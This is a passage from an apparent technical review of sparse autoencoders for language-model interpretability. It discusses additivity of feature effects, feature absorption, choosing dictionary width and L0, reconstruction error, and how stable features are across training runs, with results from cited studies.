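Two other differences may contribute to the gap. First, rotated vectors create unusual activations. Keeping only the first vector in the example leaves feature 1 at minus a third of its normal value, which would never occur in the model. With 16 features, a random rotation puts a given feature below zero or above its normal value roughly a third of the time. Second, a few learned features may have most of the effect. If an output depends on only one feature, which is either kept or removed, the effects always add exactly, however curved the later layers are. A rotation spreads that feature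 over all 16 vectors, so the curvature can make their effects less additive. Concentrating an effect in a few features is useful for explanation, but it doesn't mean that the effects of several features add well.

### Adding pairs, and combining steering directions

A sum of single-feature effects can be extended with a term for each pair of features, which adds 120 terms for 16 features. The researchers measured rank fidelity, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs on subsets they had not used for fitting. Adding pairs improved rank fidelity in all 18 settings and raised the average from 0.978 to 0.996. Adding 120 randomly chosen three-feature terms instead did not work as well, so the improvement was not just due to having more terms.

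Single effects were good enough for ranking subsets in these settings, but they were much less reliable for steering. The researchers took 16 published steering features for Llama 3.1 8B, each at a different layer, and measured the share of correct answers under 1,024 combinations of them on 1,400 difficult multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A sum of single effects explained about a third of the variance (SAR₁ was 0.64). Including the effects of pairs lowered the unexplained share to 0.39 and raised rank fidelity from 0.587 to 0.779.

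The gain was uneven across subjects. In chemistry, rank fidelity rose from 0.32 to 0.71, but it fell in four of the 14 subjects, most clearly in law (0.51 to 0.42). Each subject had only 100 questions, and a model with 137 coefficients can overfit. The steering result is not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because accuracy depends only on which option scores highest, so a small shift in the scores can change several answers or none. An edit at one layer also alters the input to the edits at later layers. Still, anyone combining several steering features should test the combination itself.

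### Attribution graphs near the threshold

Many explanations trace features through several layers with an attribution graph. Its links show how strongly each feature at one layer influences the scores of features at the next, based on derivatives of the unedited model. These links are added up to predict the result of an edit. A rule that selects which features are active, such as TopK, can make this sum wrong even when the effects on the scores add exactly. Suppose a TopK SAE with k = 1 has scores of 1.0 for feature P and 0.7 for feature Q, and removing either of two earlier features lowers P's score by 0.2. Removing one leaves P active at 0.8 and Q at 0, but removing both lowers P's score to 0.6, so P switches off and Q's activation rises to 0.7.

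Li found that most single ablations change which features are active at the next layer, and also measured how much this affects predictions of the change in the code. An error of 0 means a perfect prediction, and predicting no change gives an error of 1. For a pair of TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the usual graph had a median error of 0.739 when one feature was set to zero. Li's "margin graph", which adds the predicted changes to all the scores and then applies the selection rule again, reduced the error to 0.121. For a pair of ReLU SAEs, whose codes don't jump when the set of active features changes, the usual graph's error was only 0.075.

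The improvement did not extend to large edits. When Li removed all 16 active features at once, the margin graph did slightly worse than the usual one (0.670 compared with 0.631). It also predicted the model's output less accurately. On subject-verb agreement, its average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. The features that switch on or off exaggerate the change in the activation. In the real model, a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess, but the prediction held that error fixed.

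The fragility near the threshold is therefore weak evidence about whether effects on the output add. Running the model again avoids the problem, and it was also faster in Li's test on a data-centre GPU (2.9 milliseconds for 48 edits, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for the margin graph).

### Features that work in groups

Some features make sense only alongside others. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for groups of features that often fire on the same token in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. One GPT-2 group has a feature for each day of the week and an eighth that looks like a second "Tuesday" feature when viewed alone. Within the group, it marks any day without a space before it. In Gemma, a group that responds to the word "of" includes one feature for "some of" and another for "all of". The group has no separate features for "many of" and "almost all of", but the relative values of the "some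 of" and "all of" features distinguish these phrases.

These cases are exceptions, since most features in the groups could still be interpreted alone, and the groups became smaller and rarer in wider dictionaries. The cases also concern only what features mean, so they leave open whether the features' effects add. The "Tuesday" lookalike and the feature for Friday could each contribute separately to the output, even though a reader needs both to understand the token.

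Conversely, features can interact strongly without occurring together especially often. *PolySAE* (2026) adds products of two or three feature values to the decoder, so a combination of features can contribute something that none of them contributes alone. For example, the product of a "coffee" feature and a "star" feature corresponded to texts about Starbucks. The strength of these products did not simply follow how often the features occurred together. Such a decoder captures interactions within the activation, but later layers can still introduce others.

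Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether groups of features control a model's behaviour better than single features (*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*). They linked features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B whose values rose and fell together over a prompt. This produced groups for countries and for relations such as "capital city". Removing the China group and amplifying the Nigeria group made the model answer a question about China's capital with "Abuja". The table compares each group with its most influential feature.

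| What the edit changes | Single feature | Whole group |
|---|---|---|
| The country | 83% | 96% |
| The relation | 83% | 93% |
| Both at once | 75% | 90% |

If changing the country and changing the relation succeeded independently, both would succeed about 89% of the time (0.96 × 0.93), close to the observed 90%. Combined edits succeeded less often on other tasks, at 64% for translating words and 19% for transforming verbs.

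The comparison shows that one feature often covers only part of a concept. It doesn't show that the features work only together, because editing a group is also a larger intervention, spread over many layers. To test that, Deng and colleagues would have had to compare each group's effect with the sum of its members' effects. They also passed the SAE's reconstructions to the model without adding back the reconstruction error.

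### Making features more orthogonal

Edits combine badly partly because their directions overlap and interfere. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.46 between the steering vectors for "casual" and "empathetic", so adding both overshoots. The similarity between "concise" and "expert" is −0.45, so those two partly cancel. *ORBIT* avoids the problem by giving each trait its own subspace, perpendicular to the others.

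Several SAE designs try to reduce overlap during training:

- Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, penalise high cosine similarity between features, mainly to prevent absorption and merged concepts.
- *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises overlap between one feature's encoder direction and another's decoder direction, so that adding one feature has little effect on the score of the other.
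- *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) chooses features one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. This discourages overlap between broad and narrow concepts but allows it among similar ones.

Some overlap is unavoidable when features outnumber dimensions, but it is small in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. Training can remove the larger overlaps between particular features.

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tested whether this makes edits cleaner. They derive an upper limit on the unintended change in the output when someone raises feature j by δ. The part of the limit that depends on the edit is proportional to

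δ² × the sum, over every other feature k, of (vₖ · vⱼ)².

They then trained an SAE with a penalty on overlap, inserted it into Gemma 2 2B and fine-tuned the model around it. In 3,960 tests on school mathematics problems, they replaced the feature for one male first name with the feature for another. The new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% of the time without one. The model solved about the same number of problems in both cases.

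The evidence for less interference overall is weaker. The edited answers shared 77.3% of the original wording with the strongest penalty and 76.3% with no penalty, while two milder penalties gave lower figures (74.6% and 73.0%). The task is an easy test of whether an edit leaves the reasoning unchanged, because a person's name has no bearing on the arithmetic. Because Miller and colleagues changed the model to suit the dictionary, the features describe the new model, not the original.

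Whether two features' effects on the output add depends on what the later layers do with them, so orthogonality can't guarantee it. Perpendicular features still interact if a later layer responds when either is present, as in the second row of the two-feature table. If the later layers are linear, the effects add exactly, even when the features overlap. Less overlap does make it easier to change one feature's value without disturbing another's.

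## How large must the dictionary be, and how many features may be active at once?

Dictionary width limits how many concepts can have a feature, and L0 limits how many of those features are active on an average input. The two budgets are linked, because the average feature in a dictionary of m features fires on a share

L0 / m

of tokens. With an L0 of 50, this is 0.3% for 16,384 features and 0.005% for a million. Widening a dictionary without raising L0 therefore makes its features rarer and usually more specific.

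Each budget can be too small or too large.

| Budget | Too small | Too large |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Rare concepts have no feature, and concepts that often occur together share one | Concepts split, narrow features absorb parts of broad ones, and some features never fire |
| L0 | Features pick up parts of related concepts, and absorption increases | Many different dictionaries reconstruct the activations well, so features may again mix concepts |

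### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting is often harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that has one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". A researcher who wants to find all tokens that start with either can use both features.

Absorption causes more trouble because it leaves gaps that are hard to predict. In another of these SAEs, with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59, one feature identified tokens starting with "S" fairly well (F1 = 0.81). But it didn't fire on "short", which the model can spell, and a feature for the word "short" fired instead.

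The "short" feature also carried the information about the first letter. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a supervised classifier, about a fifth of the main feature's. But its value was about five times as high, so it added roughly the same amount of that direction to the activation. Removing it affected the model's choice of first letter far more than removing any other feature did. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues took the "starts with S" component out of the feature before removing it.

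This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the features "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular unit directions s and t. The activation for the word "sand" contains only s, while the activation for "short" contains both at strength 1.

| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | s and t | s and (s + t)/√2 |
| Code for "sand" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code for "short" | (1, 1) | (0, √2) |
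| Features active on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of values on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

A ReLU encoder can produce the second pair of codes by computing the first feature's score as the strength of s minus the strength of t. Absorption adds no reconstruction error here because "short" always starts with "S", so the SAE never has to reconstruct the direction t alone. The "green circle" feature differs because green things and circles also occur separately.

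Absorption can occur even when the SAE has exactly the right number of features. Chanin and colleagues reproduced it with four known directions and an SAE with four features. When the four concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one concept occurred only together with another, the SAE showed absorption for that pair and recovered the other two correctly.

They then looked for absorption of first letters in hundreds of SAEs for three language models. They counted a case as absorption when the classifier detected the letter, all the letter's features were inactive, and a single other feature clearly had the largest effect on the model's answer. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. The count is probably too low, because it misses cases in which several features share the absorbed information. But the rates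 may be lower for concepts other than spelling, since every word has a first letter and almost any word feature can absorb it.

### Setting L0 too low

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0, the average number of features active at once, has a correct value, and that an SAE learns the wrong features if L0 is set too high or too low. Researchers often treat L0 as a free choice between shorter codes and better reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built activations from 50 perpendicular directions, of which 11 were present on average, with random correlations in which ones occurred together. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the directions. At an L0 of 18, many features were correct but others were mixtures of directions, and at an L0 of 5, every feature was a mixture.

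Training produces these mixtures because they lower reconstruction error. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that only one feature can be active, and that concepts A and B have perpendicular directions. Half the inputs contain both concepts at strength 1, a quarter contain only A, and a quarter contain only B. With correct features, the SAE misses one concept whenever both are present, so the average squared error is 0.5. If the feature for A tilts towards B by an angle θ, the error becomes

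¼ sin²θ + ½ (1 − sin 2θ).

The first term is the loss on inputs that contain only A, and the second is the error on inputs that contain both. The total is 0.34 at 10° and is lowest, at 0.11, at about 38°. For small angles, the first term grows in proportion to θ² while the second falls in proportion to θ, so a slight tilt always lowers the total.

Features can also mix concepts that tend to exclude each other, with one concept entering negatively. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a "French poetry" feature that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Steering with it would also push the model away from Harry Potter, which may not correspond to any meaningful change. They suspect this explains some of the disappointing results of steering with SAEs.

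Setting L0, the number of features active at once, too low early in training is hard to correct later. When L0 started at 2 and was raised to the correct value of 11, many features stayed wrong. Starting at 20 and lowering it to 11 gave the correct features. It is therefore safer to start high when the right value is uncertain.

### Setting L0 too high

If an input contains one concept but two features can be active, many pairs of directions add up to that concept, so training for reconstruction does little to favor the correct direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* measured this effect with TopK SAEs on artificial activations. The small network represented 22 concepts well, and the table shows how many of them had a matching feature. A feature matches a concept if the absolute cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the concept's direction is at least 0.9.

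| k | Reconstruction loss | Concepts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01064 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.00166 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.00060 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.00031 | 11% |

From the first row to the last, the reconstruction loss fell by a factor of 34 while most of the correct features disappeared. Anyone choosing among these SAEs by reconstruction loss would have picked the one with the fewest correct features.

Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a similar result from an experiment with 128 known concepts and the same threshold. TopK recovered 98.4% of the concepts at K = 20 but only 23.4% at K = 50. The experiment comes from research on Group Bias Adaptation, a different training method that Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. The method adjusts each feature's offset until the feature fires at about its target frequency, which differs between groups of features. They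 describe the method as free of tuning, but it depends on suitable targets. It recovered 100% of the concepts when the targets covered the range of frequencies in the data and 3.9% when they did not.

### Finding L0 for a real model

Nobody knows how many concepts a language model's activation contains, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect way to check L0. They average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. A wrong L0 makes features mix concepts, and features that mix the same concepts resemble one another, so this average should be lowest near the correct L0, as it was in their artificial data.

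They trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers restricted to a few features performed best near 200. Since many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, they conclude that most SAEs in common use are too sparse.

The earlier research on first letters suggests lower values. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2 from Google DeepMind, the features that best matched first letters came from SAEs with an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The two results need not conflict, because they concern different concepts and different types of SAE, but they make it less plausible that one L0 is correct for a whole model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that an L0 of 750 was too high for some features and too low for others.

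JumpReLU may handle this variation better because each feature has its own threshold. At high L0, JumpReLU SAEs did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at identifying concepts using a few features. In one layer of Gemma, the similarity measure stayed nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, so it is most useful for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low.

### The cost of keeping concepts separate

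Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, add a third quantity to the usual choice between sparsity and accuracy. The rate is L0, the distortion is the average squared reconstruction error, and the polysemanticity is

P = the average, over features i, of 1 − (the largest squared cosine similarity between vᵢ and any concept's direction).

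A feature aligned with one concept contributes 0, and a feature halfway between two perpendicular concepts contributes 0.5. Researchers can calculate P only when they know the concepts' directions.

The general result follows almost directly from the definitions, because a limit on P rules out some SAEs, and the best remaining one can't have a lower error at the same L0 than the best one overall. To calculate how much the limit increases the error, Mencattini and colleagues assume that the concepts have perpendicular directions and are either present or absent, that the SAE has no offsets, and that each feature represents one whole concept or an exact sum of several.

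Suppose an SAE has two features for three concepts in customer reviews, and both features can be active at once. Of the reviews, 10% mention only a refund, 10% only a complaint, 30% both a refund and a complaint, 30% only parking, and 20% none of the three.

| The two features | L0 | Average squared error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund; complaint | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Refund; parking | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
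| Complaint; parking | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Refund and complaint together; parking | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

With separate features, L0 and the error always add up to 1.1, the average number of concepts in a review, because each concept present adds 1 to L0 if it has a feature and 1 to the error if it doesn't. The merged feature gives a lower total because it represents two concepts with one active feature in 30% of the reviews, even though it makes an error in the 20% that mention only a refund or only a complaint.

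Whether merging helps depends on how often the concepts occur together. Mencattini and colleagues stress that this differs from correlation, since two very common concepts can often occur together by chance. In this example, a third feature would reduce the error to zero and keep all three concepts separate, but L0 would rise to 1.1. Extra width therefore helps separate concepts only if L0 can rise too.

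They also used the result to check common measures of interpretability. They compared pairs of TopK SAEs for Gemma in which one SAE was at least as good as the other on both L0 and error, and better on at least one. The theory suggests that this SAE should be more polysemantic, but automated interpretation rated it as more interpretable in 89% of pairs. The evidence against automated interpretation is limited because the theorem concerns the best possible SAE for each budget, which training may not have found.

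### How common concepts use up the width

A wider dictionary does not necessarily contain many more concepts. Michaud and colleagues model training as dividing a fixed number of features, N, among the concepts. If concept i occurs on a share pᵢ of inputs and has an average loss of Lᵢ(nᵢ) when nᵢ features represent it, training minimises

the sum, over concepts i, of pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), subject to n₁ + n₂ + … = N.

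This formula assumes that each feature serves only one concept and that different concepts occupy perpendicular spaces. As Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, absorption violates the first assumption and superposition violates the second.

For a concept that is either present or absent, the first feature removes most of the loss and further ones add nothing. If all concepts are of this kind, a dictionary of N features represents the N most common ones. A continuous concept can keep using more features, each covering a smaller range of its values. Suppose such a concept occurs on 10% of tokens, and one more feature would lower its loss by 0.001. That feature would lower the overall loss by 0.0001. A first feature for a concept that occurs on one token in 100,000 lowers that concept's loss by at most 1, and so lowers the overall loss by at most 0.00001. Training would therefore give the feature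 to the common concept, even though the rare one has none.

To see how this develops as dictionaries grow, Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that the loss for each concept is proportional to 1/n^β. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts with at least one feature grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

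N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary 100 times as wide covers only about 29 times as many concepts. In a simulation where only one very common concept was continuous, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts.

Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way, and their evidence gives some reason to doubt it. Artificial concepts that also varied in strength stopped gaining features after about two per dimension. Heavy tiling should also produce many features with nearly identical decoder directions, but they found few in Gemma Scope. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 features with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the SAE they examined closely, those neighbours never fired. An SAE for an image model had many more such pairs, though these may simply have been duplicates.

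A dictionary can lack features for rare concepts even when none of the concepts are continuous. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept was, the larger a dictionary had to be to contain a feature for it. Many features in their dictionaries never fired on a large sample of text, so the dictionaries were effectively smaller than their widths suggest.

| Width | Share of features that never fired | Features that fired |
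|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

A dictionary 32 times as wide thus had only about 11 times as many working features. Better training can prevent many features from dying. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, and only 7% of them were dead. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead features to predict the reconstruction error. Without such measures, up to 90% of the features died in their tests. A large share of dead features is therefore poor evidence that there are no more concepts for the dictionary to represent.

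Even working features may not represent rare concepts. When Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data, for example, the SAEs recovered mainly the most common directions. Researchers who need rare concepts can also train the specialised SAEs that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, using more text about the subject of interest or giving rare cases more weight in the loss.

### What the network itself preserves

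A dictionary can recover a concept only if the network has kept it in a recoverable form. Zhou and Klindt (2026) study whether networks do this in *Complete or Sparse*. The "capacity" in their theorems is the number of dimensions in the network's activations, not the width of an SAE.

They imagine that a list of hidden variables z produces each input, and that a network learns to predict the input's label. The true probabilities of the labels depend on z through

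p(label | z) = softmax(Wz),

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. The effective number of variables, n′, is the rank of W, which is the number of independent combinations of the variables that the labels depend on. If the activations have at least n′ dimensions, the best possible network represents these combinations linearly. If they have fewer, the best network is generically non-linear, and nobody can read the variables off with a linear map.

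Zhou and Klindt tested the threshold with n′ = 8. Non-linear networks predicted the labels better than linear ones with 2, 4 or 6 dimensions, but both made almost perfect predictions with 8 or 10.

SAEs become relevant when there are more variables than dimensions. Suppose that at most k variables are non-zero at once, and that any 2k of the variables' directions are linearly independent. Then no two codes with at most k non-zero values produce the same activation, so someone who knows the directions can recover the variables exactly. Linear independence of 2k directions requires at least 2k dimensions. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so the guarantee covers at most 1,152 active variables, however wide the dictionary is.

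An SAE also has to learn the directions, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will find them. In artificial data, the variables recovered by unsupervised dictionary learning had an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true ones when only one variable was active at a time, and the correlation fell considerably when more were active. The theorems also assume that the inputs preserve all information about the variables, that the labels follow the formula exactly and that training finds the best possible network. Zhou and Klindt think the largest gap is that real data may not come from a set of sparse variables at all.

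### Why low reconstruction error is not enough

Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature (an L0 of 1), by having a direction for every possible activation. Such a dictionary would be a lookup table, and its features would not show what any two activations have in common.

The error is still useful for seeing what more width or a higher L0 can achieve. For TopK SAEs on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted the formula

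error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln m − 0.042 ln k ln m) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k),

where an error of 1 is what one gets by always predicting the average activation. The second term does not depend on the width m, so it sets a floor that widening the dictionary cannot lower. The formula gives these errors:

| Features | k = 32 | k = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.19 |
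| No limit | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Raising k from 32 to 512 in the smaller dictionary reduces the error slightly more than making the dictionary 160 times as wide. But other measures of feature quality got worse at an L0 of 512 in SAEs for GPT-2 Small, so the lower error does not make 512 the better choice. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error.

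A small reconstruction error can still make the model's predictions much worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-feature SAE, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of the computing power. By an older measure, which compares the damage with that of setting the activations to zero, the same SAE preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. That measure is lenient because zeroing them damages the model so badly.

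The error may contain several things:

- Concepts that are too rare to have a feature, or that lost their place to stronger features on this input.
- Parts of continuous concepts that fall between the available features.
- The difference between true strengths and the values that an L1 penalty has shrunk.
- Structure that a sum of a few directions cannot represent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite evidence from Engels, Riggs and Tegmark that SAE errors may be partly non-linear.
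- Noise with no structure, which Gao and colleagues suggest as one explanation for the floor in their formula.

A wider dictionary can reduce the reconstruction error due to missing concepts, but not the error due to noise. A researcher cannot tell from the size of the error which kind it contains, and so has to search the error for the relevant concepts.

### Testing capacity for a particular explanation

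Whether a dictionary is large enough depends on what the researcher wants to explain, so the test starts with a list of concepts. If the researcher wants to explain why a model labelled a restaurant review as negative, the list might include disappointment, high prices, sarcasm and star ratings. For each concept, the researcher collects texts that contain it and similar texts that do not.

Next, the researcher trains a linear classifier, called a probe, on the original activations as a benchmark for what the features could detect. The researcher then tests the best single feature, small groups of features, and new probes trained on the reconstruction and on the reconstruction error. All the tests should use the same labelled examples, with separate texts for the final scores.

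| Result | Likely reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The probe on the original activations fails | This layer may not represent the concept linearly | Try another layer or a non-linear probe before changing the SAE |
| One feature does about as well as the probe | The capacity is sufficient for this concept | Test whether the feature affects the output |
| Only a small group does as well | The concept has split | Use the group in the explanation |
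| A feature works except on certain words, where narrower features fire | Absorption | Add the narrower features, or try a narrower dictionary or a higher L0 |
| The concept is detectable in the error but not in the reconstruction | The SAE has left it out | Increase the width or L0, or add training data about the concept |
| The concept is detectable in the reconstruction but not with a few features | Many features each carry a part of it | Vary L0, or try another type of SAE |

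In the first-letter tests, no Gemma Scope SAE had features that performed as well as the probes. Gao and colleagues looked for the best single feature for each of 61 concepts in SAEs for GPT-2 Small. Wider dictionaries generally did better. Increasing k, the number of features active at once, improved the results at first and then made them worse.

The comparison must also give both methods the same information. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a study in which classifiers using SAE features from the whole text seemed to have an advantage over probes, but the advantage shrank when the researchers included probes that could also use the whole text. A probe can still beat a feature for reasons other than the SAE's capacity, because it is trained on labels and may rely on a cue that merely accompanies the concept. A "sarcasm" probe might respond to exclamation marks, and an SAE doesn't need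 to match accuracy gained that way.

Varying width and L0 separately helps to identify why a dictionary misses a concept. If a feature for sarcasm appears only in wider dictionaries, the narrower ones probably lacked room for it. If the feature is already present and fires on more sarcastic reviews as L0 rises, stronger features were probably crowding it out at lower L0. Testing sincere reviews as well would show whether the feature also fires more often where it shouldn't, since a higher L0 improved recall but lowered precision in the first-letter tests.

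If neither change helps, the training data may contain too few examples of the concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained most of their SAEs on 500 million tokens, where a concept that occurs on one token in a million appears only about 500 times. Adding training text about the concept may then help more than widening the dictionary.

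## Do the coordinates stay the same across training runs and after fine-tuning?

An SAE's features depend partly on the random weights it starts training from, so two runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different dictionaries of features. Suppose one SAE decomposes a model's activations on a negative restaurant review into "disappointment" and "high prices", while another that reconstructs the activations equally well decomposes them into "broken promises" and "complaints about value". If every feature in one dictionary has a close counterpart in the other, the two explanations are equivalent. If not, a researcher who has only one of the dictionaries can't tell how much of the explanation describes the model and how much comes from the random start. Fine-tuning causes a related problem, because the model changes while the dictionary stays fixed.

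### Measuring agreement between dictionaries

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers have to pair up the features of two dictionaries before comparing them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They run it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder weights. A feature counts as shared if both pairings give it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. This threshold allows an angle of up to about 46°, but unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost never that close.

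A simpler way to match a feature is to find the most similar decoder direction in the other dictionary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) does this across many runs and estimates the probability that a feature reappears as the share of other runs that contain a match.

After pairing the features, researchers can also compare the codes two SAEs give to the same input, using the Jaccard overlap of the active features or the distance between the codes. To compare subspaces, they find the few dimensions that capture most of the variation among one run's directions, then measure how much of the other run's variation those dimensions capture.

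These measures can disagree. Suppose activations fill a plane, and run A learns directions at 0°, 120° and 240° while run B learns directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Both sets span the plane, and either can reconstruct every point exactly with at most two active features. Yet no direction in A has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any direction in B. An activation of length 1 at 0° has one active feature in A but two in B, at 60° and 300°, each with a value of 1.

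### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 features on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Wider dictionaries and a larger k reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it.

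Some features that appeared in only one run had high automated interpretation scores, although shared features scored better on average. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.87. A single run can therefore lack interpretable features that would appear in another run.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on GPT-2 and found more agreement. On average, a feature had a probability of about 0.75 of reappearing in another run. Several things could explain the gap between the studies, including the narrower dictionary and the matching rule, which ignored the encoder. Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table shows the results for several types of SAE.

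| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |

ReLU gave the most repeatable features but the worst reconstructions. Among the TopK SAEs, the one with the fewest active features was the most stable, but that doesn't show that it describes the model most accurately. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too low an L0 makes features mix concepts that occur together. If the same mixture lowers the loss in every run, it will reappear in every run. Feature absorption could be repeatable for the same reason.

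Stability can still help distinguish SAEs trained on a trained model from those trained on a model with random weights, which automated interpretation scores often cannot do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply.

All these runs saw the data in the same order. Runs with different data might agree less.

### Unstable features in reproducible subspaces

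An unstable feature may represent something other runs didn't learn, or something they divided up differently, as in the example of the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second possibility. The unstable features in a GPT-2 dictionary occupied the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. The main dimensions of one run's unstable features also captured nearly as much of the variation among a second run's unstable features as the second run's own main dimensions did.

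The comparison with a run's own dimensions matters because these subspaces are large. Even an unrelated 450-dimensional subspace would capture about 59% of the variation among random directions. In a second test, a classifier trained to recognise one run's unstable features from their decoder directions worked almost as well on another run.

An experiment on artificial data shows how this pattern can arise. Of 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, 80 were unrelated and 20 lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. Crowding directions into a plane is therefore enough to cause instability, though Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that not every unstable feature in a language model necessarily has this cause. Concepts represented along a curve, such as the days of the week,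 are plausible candidates for this kind of instability, since an SAE can tile a circle with features starting from any angle.

Unstable features also seem to matter less individually. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. The researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for this difference, and still saw much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. An explanation built on the main stable features may therefore survive retraining even if a tenth of the dictionary is lost. Descriptions of unstable features used the word "substring" more often than those of stable features (39% versus 11%) and "phrase" less often (4% versus 32%).

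One remedy is to pool the features of several runs, remove near-duplicates and keep those that reappear most often. After brief further training, dictionaries built this way explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones and contained few unstable features. But this training also made some features less stable, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction.

### No width gives a canonical dictionary

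Dictionary width is another source of disagreement. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (indivisible). They argue that small dictionaries are incomplete and large ones are not atomic, so no width gives a canonical set.

To test whether a smaller SAE's features were complete, researchers added features to it from a larger SAE. Adding a feature that resembled an existing one usually made the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then counted the same information twice. Adding a feature with no close counterpart usually improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller SAE had been missing information. In one GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size, including one that responded to "make sure".

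To test atomicity, they trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large one. It rewrote each direction as a sum of about four more basic directions, drawn from a set of 2,304. For example, it split the feature for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with "E", among others. A language model that saw only descriptions of the parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time (guessing would give 20%). The parts also resembled the features of small SAEs trained directly on the original model.

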